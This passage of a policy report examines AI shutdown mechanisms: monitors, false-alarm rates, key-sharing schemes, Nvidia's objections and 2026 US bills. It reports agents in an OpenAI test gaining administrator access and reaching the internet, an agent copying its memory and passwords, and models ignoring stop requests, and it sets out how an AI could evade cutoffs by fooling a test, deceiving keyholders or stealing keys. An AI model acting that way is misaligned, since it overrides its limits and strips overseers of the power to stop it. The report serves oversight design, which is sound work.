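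The simplest of these is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains with a model of three neurons. A researcher records each neuron's activity while the model processes many texts about cats, then averages it, getting, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To check new activity, the probe multiplies each neuron's value by the matching average and adds the results. Activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores about 0.67, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

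A probe for deception would work the same way, and the arithmetic is simple enough to build into a circuit. But the pattern comes from data, so the probe is still a learned component, and nobody can list in advance everything else that might match the pattern.

Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defense. Researchers have not fully explained how a large model works, so it is hard to know what a monitor has missed. Astral Codex Ten reports that earlier methods gave different teams different maps of the same model, and that a pattern that seemed to represent God could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers used such maps to detect lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

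For now, internal monitors make more sense as an additional trigger than as the only one. They might catch a plan that breaks no fixed limit. But they might also misclassify a plan, and a fixed limit would still work in that case.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate test causes mistaken shutdowns if it runs often enough. Suppose a test runs once a minute and gives one false alarm per million runs. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so a site would shut down by mistake roughly once every two years. Across 1,000 sites, that would be more than one mistaken shutdown every day.

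If real emergencies happened once a century at each site, only about one trip in 54 would be genuine. Staff would have good reason to assume that any given trip was false, and the German survey of machine guards suggests that some of them would bypass the cutoff.

Using two tests can reduce either mistakes or misses, depending on how they are combined. The table assumes that each test misses 5% of real emergencies and that the two tests err independently:

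| Rule for tripping | False trips at one site | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | Once in 1.9 years | 5% |
| Either of two tests | About once a year | 0.25% |
| Both tests together | Once in 1.9 million years | 9.75% |

The 1.9 million years would be far too optimistic in practice. If a tenth of the false alarms had a cause that affected both tests, such as a network fault, a site that required both tests to agree would trip by mistake about once every 19 years. That might still be acceptable, but requiring both would also let an agent avoid the cutoff by fooling only one test, when it would have to fool both if either could trip the cutoff.

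The choice of trigger should depend partly on the consequences of a trip. A false alarm once a year is a minor nuisance if the action is easy to reverse, such as pausing one agent for ten minutes. But an operator might reasonably want two different kinds of evidence before a mechanism automatically cuts the power to a building.

### Automatic trips and human decisions

A person can notice things that a trip condition leaves out, such as a scheduled test or a hospital that depends on the system. But people are slow, and they may not act on an alarm. On 27 June 2026, three weeks before OpenAI stopped its tests, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the scanning to a security test whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be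 stopped. Scanning is normal in hacking exercises, which may have made it seem less alarming.

On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took it offline and made repairs, and tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. An automatic cutoff on 27 June would have prevented some of this only if people had then kept the tests stopped until they understood the problem. Deciding when to restart is as important as deciding when to stop, and it is harder to automate.

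OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that AI companies need safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation, since automated limits can act on a warning no one yet understands. Knight Capital lost about $10 million for each minute it spent on diagnosis.

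The AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill, would instead let the secretary of homeland security decide when to order a shutdown or slowdown. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, loss of control, and attempts by an AI to conceal its abilities or evade shutdown. Deaths and losses are fairly easy to count, but they can trigger a shutdown only after the harm has occurred. Knight would have reached $100 million in losses in about ten minutes. Concealment could give an earlier warning, though officials would probably need a learned monitor or an admission from the company to discover it.

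The strongest reason to keep a person involved is the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and S the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average if:

p × H > S

Suppose H is $1 billion. If the system only helps office staff write reports and S is $1 million, stopping it is worthwhile when p is above 0.1%. If hospitals or a power company depend on the system and S is $300 million, p has to be above 30%. Money is a crude measure of a delayed operation or a winter blackout, but these thresholds are so far apart that a single one for all systems would work badly. If a warning has a 5% chance of being right, operators should stop the office assistant at once, but at the hospital they should send someone to investigate.

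A graded response, like the one Ma and colleagues propose for chips, avoids some of this conflict. Fixed limits and learned monitors could automatically throttle an agent, freeze its spending or block new connections, while a person decides whether to cut off a whole service. If that person doesn't respond, the system should not keep running indefinitely. OpenAI's emergency procedure guards against this with a 30-minute limit.

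Lowering the cost of stopping hospital and utility systems is better than exempting them from automatic trips altogether. An exemption would make their computers the safest place for an agent to run, and in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, an agent already breaks into both. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who can still do the work themselves, and practice in switching over. If such preparations cut the cost of stopping the hospital system from $300 million to $20 million, the probability needed to justify a stop would fall from 30% to 2%.

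## How can the switch be protected from its holders and from attackers?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of the reason for the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models also had.

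If Sacks was right, an operator had refused to act on a real danger. If Anthropic was right, a government had misused its power to stop a system. Custody of a cutoff, meaning control over who can use or disable it, can fail in either of these ways and in at least three others:

| How custody fails | A measure against it | What the measure can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| The operator refuses to stop the system | Let an outside party order the stop | Attackers and governments gain a remote switch to seize or misuse |
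| The operator removes or bypasses the device | Build it into the chip, with no local override | Nobody on site can undo a mistaken or malicious stop |
| The AI system deceives or persuades the people in charge | Make the stop automatic | An attacker can cause a stop by faking the trip condition |
| An outsider triggers or disables the cutoff | Keep the keys offline, with several holders | A genuine stop takes longer |
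| A government or rival abuses the cutoff | Require several independent parties to agree | A few holders can protect a dangerous system by refusing |

Some operators have no reliable way to stop a system. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. OpenAI had a way to stop its security tests in June, but its on-call staff advised against using it. The company now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. These would prevent staff from refusing a shutdown, but would also remove their chance to catch a false alarm.

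Electricity meters raised the same problem years earlier. In *Who Controls the off Switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria warned that utilities were about to install hundreds of millions of smart meters with a remote off switch, intended mainly for moving customers who didn't pay their bills to prepaid service. An attacker who gained control of the switch could black out millions of homes. The Register (2010) reports that they suggested shared control and a local override. An override would suit a household, which has no reason to cut off its own power, but on an AI chip it would return control of the cutoff to the operator.

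An AI system could also use the switch against people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn that a misaligned system might manipulate a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computing infrastructure. It might, for example, switch off the computers that people were using to monitor it.

### Sharing the keys

The usual protection against a bad or careless holder is to require several holders to agree. Petrie suggests that independent parties hold the keys that sign chip licenses, so that a thief who stole one key could not issue a license. Proposals differ on how many holders must agree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that begin a large training run only after every party has approved it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) mentions a looser rule, in which a chip needs signatures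 from only a set number of the holders.

Sastry and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear weapons, the permissive action link, which is a lock inside a weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right codes. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a two-man rule, under which two people must each enter a different code at nearly the same time, so that nobody can arm a weapon alone.

The locks originally had a different purpose, however. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, explains that the United States wanted to keep control of weapons that its allies physically held, or that an invading army might capture. A government that exports AI chips is in a similar position, since the buyer has the hardware and the government wants a say in its use.

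The Pentagon worried that a fault in the locks or procedures would keep it from using the weapons in a war. The nuclear security expert Bruce Blair later said that the launch code for Minuteman missiles had been set to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied that anyone used such a code to enable a missile. Bellovin points out that the story concerns controls on the missiles, not the locks inside the warheads, but doesn't find it surprising given the Pentagon's fears. An authorizer afraid of interrupting legitimate work could similarly weaken a chip cutoff by issuing licenses that last five years.

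Suppose five parties, such as a regulator, an auditor and an international body, each hold one key, and any three can act together. If each party is available 90% of the time, the probability that at least three are available is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each party, the probability of controlling at least three is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

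The group can therefore act about 99% of the time, and an attacker can act in its place about 0.1% of the time. Both numbers are better than for a single holder:

| Signatures needed | The group can act | An attacker can act in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 23% |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.00003% |

These figures assume that the holders fail independently. A single event, such as a flaw in a storage device that all five used, could give an attacker every key. A 1% chance of such an event would raise the attacker's chance of success under the three-of-five rule from 0.1% to 1.1%. If a network failure cut off all five holders 5% of the time, the group could act only 94% of the time. An AI system could also defeat the whole group by sending every holder the same convincing false report.

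Requiring every signature is also risky because a holder can lose a key. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of experts in codes, ran an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. The society required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that it had to cancel the result because one trustee lost a key. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) says the society then changed to a two-of-three system. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, this change reduces the chance of a failed election from about 3% to 0.03%, but it allows two trustees to collude.

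Holders also need somewhere safe to keep their keys. Petrie recommends hardware security modules, devices that store a key and use it to sign messages without revealing it. These make a key hard to copy, but they don't stop someone from persuading the holder to sign.

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a theft. With a million chips in 100 batches, one stolen key would still unlock 10,000 chips, the number that Petrie's design aims to keep out of unauthorized hands. More batches also mean more keys to protect. If each of the 100 keys had an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one would be 63%. If the authorizer kept them all in the same vault, one burglary might expose every batch.

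### One party to stop, several to restart

It is sensible to require three signatures for permission to run a dangerous system, but collecting them may take too long in an emergency. An asymmetric rule avoids this delay by letting any one holder stop the system while requiring several to restart it. Sastry and colleagues propose a similar scheme of digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large uses of computing power. The asymmetric rule also fits the IEC's requirement for a reset after a shutdown.

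The asymmetry makes deception harder. An AI system trying to avoid a stop would have to mislead all five holders, and one trying to restart would have to win over three. But any holder who panics can stop everything. Suppose each holder has a 70% chance of recognizing a real emergency and ordering a stop, and a 5% chance of ordering one in response to a false alarm. If there are 12 false alarms a year and the holders judge independently, the results are:

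| Who can order a stop | Real emergencies stopped | Mistaken stops |
|---|---|---|
| One designated holder | 70% | One every 20 months |
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 2.7 a year |
| Any two of five | 97% | One every 3.7 years |
| Any three of five | 84% | One every 72 years |

At the costs used earlier, 2.7 mistaken stops a year would cost about $2.7 million for an office assistant and $810 million for a system that hospitals depend on. On these figures, requiring two holders prevents nine-tenths of the mistaken stops and misses few emergencies, so it may be better for the hospital system. Stopping the system would take longer, though, because someone has to reach the second holder.

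Restarting can take far longer than stopping. The Commerce Department's order took effect within hours, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, says several weeks passed before the government lifted it. In the meantime, security staff lost access to the models they had been using to defend computer systems. Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, told ITPro that an overly aggressive cutoff could disrupt businesses overnight. ITPro adds that small companies are especially exposed because they tend to rely on the same few frontier models.

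Giving each holder only narrow powers to act alone is one way to limit the harm a single holder can do. Axios reports that MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. A graded rule could let one holder stop an agent but require two to stop an account. The holders as a group should also be able to suspend a member's right to order stops. Otherwise, an attacker with one stolen key could shut the system down again as soon as the other holders restarted it.

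The asymmetric rule is awkward to combine with expiring licenses. If all five holders had to sign each renewal, any one could stop a chip by refusing, but the chip would also stop if a holder was ill or had lost a key. All five would be available only 59% of the time. A better design would let any three holders renew a license and let any one issue a stop order that blocks renewals until three holders lift it. After a stop order, the chip would keep running until its current license expired, unless it could also receive a direct stop message.

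### What happens when nobody answers

A cutoff fails to "off" if the machine stops when permission is missing, and fails to "on" if the machine keeps running until a stop order arrives. Petrie's licensed chips fail to "off", and Forzani's module, which waits for a stop message, fails to "on". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an intermediate option, in which a chip with an expired license may keep running at reduced capacity.

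| Event | Fails to "off" | Fails to "on" | Falls to reduced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the authorizer | The chip stops when its license expires | The chip keeps running and nobody can stop it remotely | The chip slows down when its license expires |
| Someone destroys all the keys | Every chip eventually stops for good | Every chip keeps running without a working cutoff | Every chip eventually slows down for good |
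| Someone steals enough keys | The thief can keep any chip running | The thief can stop any chip | The thief can restore any chip to full speed |

Whether an attacker would try to steal or destroy the keys therefore depends on the design and the attacker's goal. A hostile government that wanted to cripple a country's data centers would try to destroy the keys to chips that fail to "off", or steal the keys to chips that fail to "on". An AI system trying to keep running would try to steal the keys to chips that fail to "off", or destroy the keys to chips that fail to "on".

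Destroying the keys would do permanent damage in Petrie's design, because the authorizer can't replace the public keys built into the chips. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all three of three copies would be one in a million. But if each also had a 1% chance of theft, the chance that a thief got at least one would rise to about 3%. Encrypting the backups reduces this risk, though someone then has to protect the key that decrypts them.

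The right default depends on what the chip is doing. For a chip in a large training run, "off" is safer, since people can resume the run from saved work. A chip that helps track aircraft should probably default to reduced capacity, if it can still do its job that way. An agent could exploit this by moving to chips that default to reduced capacity, so the authorizer would have to restrict what runs on them.

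### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, has made the fullest public case against building cutoffs into them, mainly in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, but independent researchers share some of its concerns.

Nvidia argues that a hard-wired switch is a flaw that users can't remove and that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. Good security uses several layers so that no one weakness can bring down a system, whereas a kill switch would create a single point of failure in every chip. The company's processors are also used in medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a malicious shutdown could endanger people.

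Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia says the government's access by itself undermined users' confidence.

Nvidia also rejects a comparison with phones that owners can find or wipe remotely, because those features are optional and the owner controls them. It says a chip with a kill switch would be more like a car whose dealer kept a remote control for the parking brake. It argues that customers would lose trust in American technology, which would harm the country's economy and security. It would rather offer open monitoring software that customers choose to use.

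Designers of chip cutoffs have answers to several of these points. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that its devices would have to be fully open source, auditable, and resistant to tampering even by governments. Because everyone could inspect the mechanism, it wouldn't be a secret backdoor. Petrie proposes that auditors check the chip's design and take apart a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. If a saboteur had altered 1% of chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip.

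Sastry and colleagues recommend applying controls to chips designed for AI supercomputers and excluding consumer hardware as far as possible. That would exempt game consoles and probably most medical scanners, though a hospital that used an AI model in a distant data center could still lose access to it. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly fair, because a license key lets its holder withhold permission to compute but not read what the chip is computing. Buyers might still distrust either kind of outside control.

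The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. The many security blocks in Petrie's design make it harder to run a chip without permission, but they don't make it harder to stop chips, because all the blocks halt if the authorizer issues no licenses. Shared keys and backups reduce this danger but don't remove it. Sastry and colleagues themselves think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only in specific situations where speed is especially valuable.

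One objection to an independent cutoff is that it gives an outsider control, like a parking brake that the car dealer can operate. No design can satisfy this objection, because outside control is the purpose of the cutoff. The disagreement is about whether an AI system could be dangerous enough to justify that control.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips have no feature that would let Nvidia or any remote party disable them. With its tracking requirement of November 2026, Nvidia accepted more outside control over where its chips are, but not over whether they run.

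Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't object to stopping an unsafe developer by other means. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports him saying that if AI companies can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and that governments should apply existing laws. In October 2026, Huang said that Nvidia would talk to a developer of unsafe AI and then stop supplying it with chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. But refusing to sell new chips would not stop the chips a developer already had and would leave the decision to a single company.

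For day-to-day protection, Nvidia offers OpenShell, which limits what an agent may do, and a monitor called Sentry. Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the two could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had been using them. The operator controls both tools, so they avoid the danger of an outside switch, but they wouldn't help if the operator refused to act.

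### Who would hold the power

A party that could stop most of the world's AI chips would have great political and economic power, even if it rarely did so. Sastry and colleagues note that control over computing is now fairly widely distributed. They warn that companies could try to turn a central authority against their competitors, and add that governments have used centralized power to suppress dissent and entrench inequality. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports critics' concern that even a requirement to track chips' locations could lead to more intrusive controls.

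Sharing the keys only partly solves the problem. Sastry and colleagues observe that a veto spreads power, because no one can act alone, but also concentrates it in each party that holds one. The holders must also be politically independent. If five agencies of one government each hold a key, a president who can dismiss all their directors may in effect control all five keys.

Holders also need enough information to judge a request, and some of it may be a company's trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, might help. A company might prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without showing how it trained the model, but it would be much harder to prove that an agent wasn't dangerous.

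Clear legal limits could restrain the holders too. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless" and says Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process for such decisions. In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) still found it dangerously unclear who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

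Foreign users have less protection, since they can't vote out the government that holds the switch. The June order angered Europeans, according to CEPA. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have reflected a real security concern, or been a misguided or disproportionate response, but was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. A European hospital that lost access would have had the same problem whether or not the order was aimed at Europe.

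An international group of keyholders would reduce this dependence on one country, but rivals could not safely use the asymmetric rule. If the United States and China could each stop the other's chips without its consent, either might do so during a trade dispute and then refuse to agree to a restart. Requiring both to agree to a stop would prevent this, but it would also let each country block a shutdown of its own dangerous system. They could instead give the deciding vote to a neutral party, if they could find one that they both trusted and that neither could pressure.

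## What do current laws and proposals require?

Congress has never passed a law for switching off a dangerous AI system, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Several bills would give officials clearer powers. But most, like the rules in other countries, rely on the company that runs the AI to stop it, so they fail the operator test.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides on a stop | Who carries it out |
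|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In a House committee, no vote | The company, or the homeland security secretary after an incident | The company |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Fast-track attempt failed in the Senate; House bill of the same name introduced | The company | The company |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Introduced in July, now under revision | The commerce secretary | The company |
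| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act (US) | Proposals only | A new federal regulator | The company |
| California executive order | An expert panel is to study the idea | Undecided | Undecided |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The company | The company |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law since 2024, with a later start proposed for most uses | Staff of the organization using the AI | The same staff |
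| UK amendment | Proposed by one MP | The government | The AI company or its data center |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary pledge since 2024 | The company | The company |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since 2023 | The regulator | The company |

None of the AI Kill Switch Act, SB 1047 or Article 14 requires a shutdown mechanism that the AI can't alter, or one without a learned component.

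### A forced shutdown without a cutoff law

The June order barring foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Export law controls who may receive a technology, regardless of what the technology does. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, it could have kept both models running for Americans, and a harmful agent with an American customer could have kept running too. The order worked within hours because Anthropic obeyed it and could withdraw the models from its own service, but it would not have stopped a copy on somebody else's machines.

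British export law has a similar gap. It could cover AI but would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home, according to a July 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. Keeping a model in a UK data center also gives customers little protection, according to the article, because the provider can still connect to it and shut the service down. Under its standard terms, Anthropic can suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for customers' losses. Customers could therefore bear much of the cost of a mistaken order, though they have no say in it.

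According to the same article, US technology companies now want a law with objective and transparent rules for such shutdowns. Executive Order 14409 provides for a review of frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), sent in August, senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a permanent legal framework.

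### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills expire. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, which could help a new version if this one fails.

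The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It imposes duties on a company that operates such a system, offers it to outside customers, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue. Suppose a company released its first large model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion from it that year. The company would have no duties until January 2028, because it earned nothing from the model in 2026. The homeland security secretary could close this gap, since the bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that.

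A company that meets these conditions would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference, so that the system no longer answers requests.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the system down.

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists throttling as a requirement, but under the bill the secretary would only have to consider requiring it. The secretary would also have to consider other graduated measures, such as disabling a single ability or moving customers to an older version, and the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

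The secretary can issue an emergency order only after one of four kinds of "covered incident": interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; concealment of the system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism; and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorized access to its own weights.

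The list does not include gaining money, chips or copies. If a developer told an agent to earn as much as it could and spend the money on more computing power, the agent would be pursuing its operator's intended goal, so the secretary would have no clear grounds for an order until the agent hid something, resisted a shutdown or caused enough harm. An agent that copied its own weights without permission would qualify, but one that copied only its memory and passwords, as Neon did, might not.

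The definition is otherwise very broad, because only the second kind of incident has a minimum level of harm. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, the best models failed to comply with verifiable stop requests at most 0.3% of the time. If users sent such a model a million stop requests a day, up to 3,000 might fail. The bill leaves unclear whether an instruction to stop one agent counts as an instruction to shut down the system. If it does, the company might have to report each of these failures.

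Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet, so a similar delay plus the full reporting period would total 26 days. Copies that doubled every 3.5 days would increase about 170-fold in that time. The company could act sooner, but officials might not know they needed to act.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must verify compliance and report to Congress.

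The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while it waits. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify whether the court could suspend the order in the meantime.

The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would be about 15 times the daily income of a company that earned $500 million a year from a system, but only about 15% of the daily income of one that earned $50 billion a year. Some companies might pay the fine for a while instead of obeying the order if they thought it was wrong or a rival was about to overtake them. The attorney general could also ask a court to make the company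 comply.

**Testing and internal use.** Under the bill, an incident does not count if it occurs during "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws, or during "other structured testing". Tom's Hardware points out that this would seem to exclude a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company that ran the test would have a reasonable defense.

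The June case does not fit well either. If Sacks's account was right, someone had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards, but an unexploited weakness is not a covered incident. Rep. Ted Lieu's office still cites both cases as problems the bill addresses.

The bill is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast describes it as covering systems offered to third parties, and a company with no outside customers would have no duties under the current definitions. But a company that sells one large model must be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity", and whether a system is a covered technology depends only on its computing cost. That could include an unreleased model used by the company's staff. Congress should state whether the bill covers internal models, because the self-improvement loop runs mainly inside AI companies.

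A company could meet the bill's requirements with ordinary software running alongside the AI. If the AI sabotaged that software, the secretary could order a shutdown, but the company might have no other way to carry it out. The bill does not require the shutdown mechanism to be separate from the AI, though the secretary might add such a requirement to the rules or to the voluntary standards due within 180 days. It could resemble the IEC's rule that a plant's control system must not be able to undermine its safety system.

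The bill also leaves the judgment test open, because a person decides whether to issue an emergency order but the company may rely on an AI monitor to detect the incident.

The bill fails the operator test. Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers and no switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Those companies could refuse, though they would risk fines.

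Even a cooperative company can stop only the copies it controls, not those running on weights people have already downloaded. Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill could do the most about these closed-weight models.

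### Other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Companies would decide when to use the switch, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request.

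The bill could still go through the usual process, but Kennedy told Fox News that Republican senators had "no appetite" for AI legislation (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. It would also require developers to install an emergency switch.

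Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a power it could abuse, but it isn't designed to pass the operator test. Although it would help at a company that had no means of stopping its AI, it would not have helped at OpenAI in June, when staff could have stopped the security tests but advised against doing so.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Officials could act before an incident occurred, including on models still in development. The company would still have to stop the work itself, under threat of civil or criminal penalties.

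The bill's effect on state laws is in dispute. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This might block a state duty to report incidents but allow a state requirement for a cutoff. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would keep more protective state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

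Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) covers two other proposals, neither of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These evaluators could notice a dangerous internal model much sooner than officials waiting for a report. But approval before release would not stop a model that escaped during development, and evaluators who noticed the danger would still need someone to operate the shutdown mechanism.

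The Stop Rogue AI Act mainly concerns the sensor. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want businesses and federal agencies to be able to find and stop unauthorized agents in their own networks, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them. The guidelines might have helped investigators find Neon's second server if it had been on a company network, but not if Neon had rented it under another name.

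It is doubtful that any of these bills will pass. WLRN reports that in September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

### California, Europe and China

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that came close to becoming law, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The requirement would therefore have applied during training and internal use, where Lieu's bill is weakest. It would have covered copies that the developer controlled but not copies that other people had downloaded.

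Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. He also warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. On 18 September 2026, he ordered the creation of an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI and study ways to build one, The Indian Express reports. The order does not require any company to install one. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it does not require a shutdown capability either.

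The most explicit requirement for a stop button is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which says the people overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for example in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The rule was due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027.

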